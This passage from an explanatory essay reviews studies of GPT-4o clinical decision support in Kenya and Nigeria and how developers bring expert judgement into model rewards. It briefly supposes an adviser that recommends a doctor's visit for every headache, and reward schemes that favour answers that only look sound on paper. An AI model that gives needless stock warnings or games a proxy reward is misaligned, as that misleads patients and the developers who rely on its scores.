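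Penda then built AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the clinician must look at the possible problem the model flagged before going on. The team wrote prompts containing local guidelines and examples of what deserved each colour, rather than training the model for this task, so professional judgement entered through the instructions and not through a reward. At first the tool raised red alerts for so many gaps in patients' histories that the team had to relax the standard.

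The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records from a sample of them and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When GPT-4.1 judged the visits instead, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so a developer who relied on its ratings would have reported a larger benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

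Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 of Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which again used GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment failed so rarely that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

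Experts who read 2,000 of the records, however, preferred those written with the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Some of the better ratings may reflect better notes, because the trial found no measurable improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, is therefore being generous when it describes the result as better clinical decision-making.

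Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full and 57.3% in part. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified. A reward based on the panel's view of the alerts would have scored the model highly for advice that often changed little.

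### Reading the notes and seeing the patient

In the Kenyan trial, the experts judged records without meeting the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether this makes a difference. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers with three years' training examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient without seeing the model's comments, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Because of a fault in the records system, only 491 of the patients counted for these ratings.

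The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans higher than the original ones. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in the plans, and the revised plans were no closer to their own than the original ones were.

Laboratory results supported the judgements of the physicians who had seen the patients. After the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that would have. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions, and their treatment matched the test results no better than before.

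The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Their review therefore did little to filter out the bad suggestions.

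Missing information explains only part of the result. The model had only the health worker's notes, so if the health worker had missed a symptom, a plan could be consistent with the notes but wrong for the patient. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but most of the gap remained.

The study measured the quality of decisions rather than recovery, because nobody used the revised plans to treat patients. The physicians' judgement is also imperfect, and many of the patients had problems that health workers would normally refer. But the finding applies directly to rewards built from expert ratings, because a physician who marks a policy's answers from the text alone is in the same position as the academic reviewers. The reward will then favour plans that make sense on paper.

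### What developers have disclosed

None of these medical studies changed a model's reward, so they can't show whether training on expert criteria would have led to better decisions. Linking such training to decisions requires knowing how developers trained the models people use. Developers often mention experts, but an expert who tests a finished model influences it differently from one whose judgement supplies the reward.

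| System | Source of professional judgement | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M1 | Medical experts, in unstated numbers | Training, through a reward model |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Testing, though others later trained on the criteria |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025 | Experienced model designers | Testing before release |
| AI Consult | Penda's clinical staff | Prompts and alert thresholds |
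| DR. INFO | HealthBench's physicians | Testing |
| Intuit's business adviser | No financial experts named | A judge model supplied the reward |

The line between testing and training is less clear than the table suggests. Ravichandran and colleagues used HealthBench to test their clinical assistant, DR. INFO, and to find areas for improvement. Its lowest scores were for completeness (0.58) and seeking context (0.62), and its highest was for communication (0.75). If the company changes the product to raise the two low scores, the judgement of HealthBench's physicians will have shaped it without being used as a training reward. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one that scores best is also optimising for the test, though more slowly than with GRPO.

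OpenAI is fairly open about its rewards. It says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. It also says that the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour, but it doesn't give the weights. It doesn't explain who decides that a medical answer is correct, whether questions about health or money get different signals from questions about recipes, or how much user ratings count now that it has withdrawn the update.

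These details would matter most to someone investigating why a deployed adviser's behaviour changed. Suppose a new version starts to recommend a doctor's visit for every headache. The cause could be a physician's criterion, a safety rule, a judge model that rewards stock warnings, or users who rate cautious answers highly. Each would need a different fix, and an outsider can't identify the cause from the answers alone.
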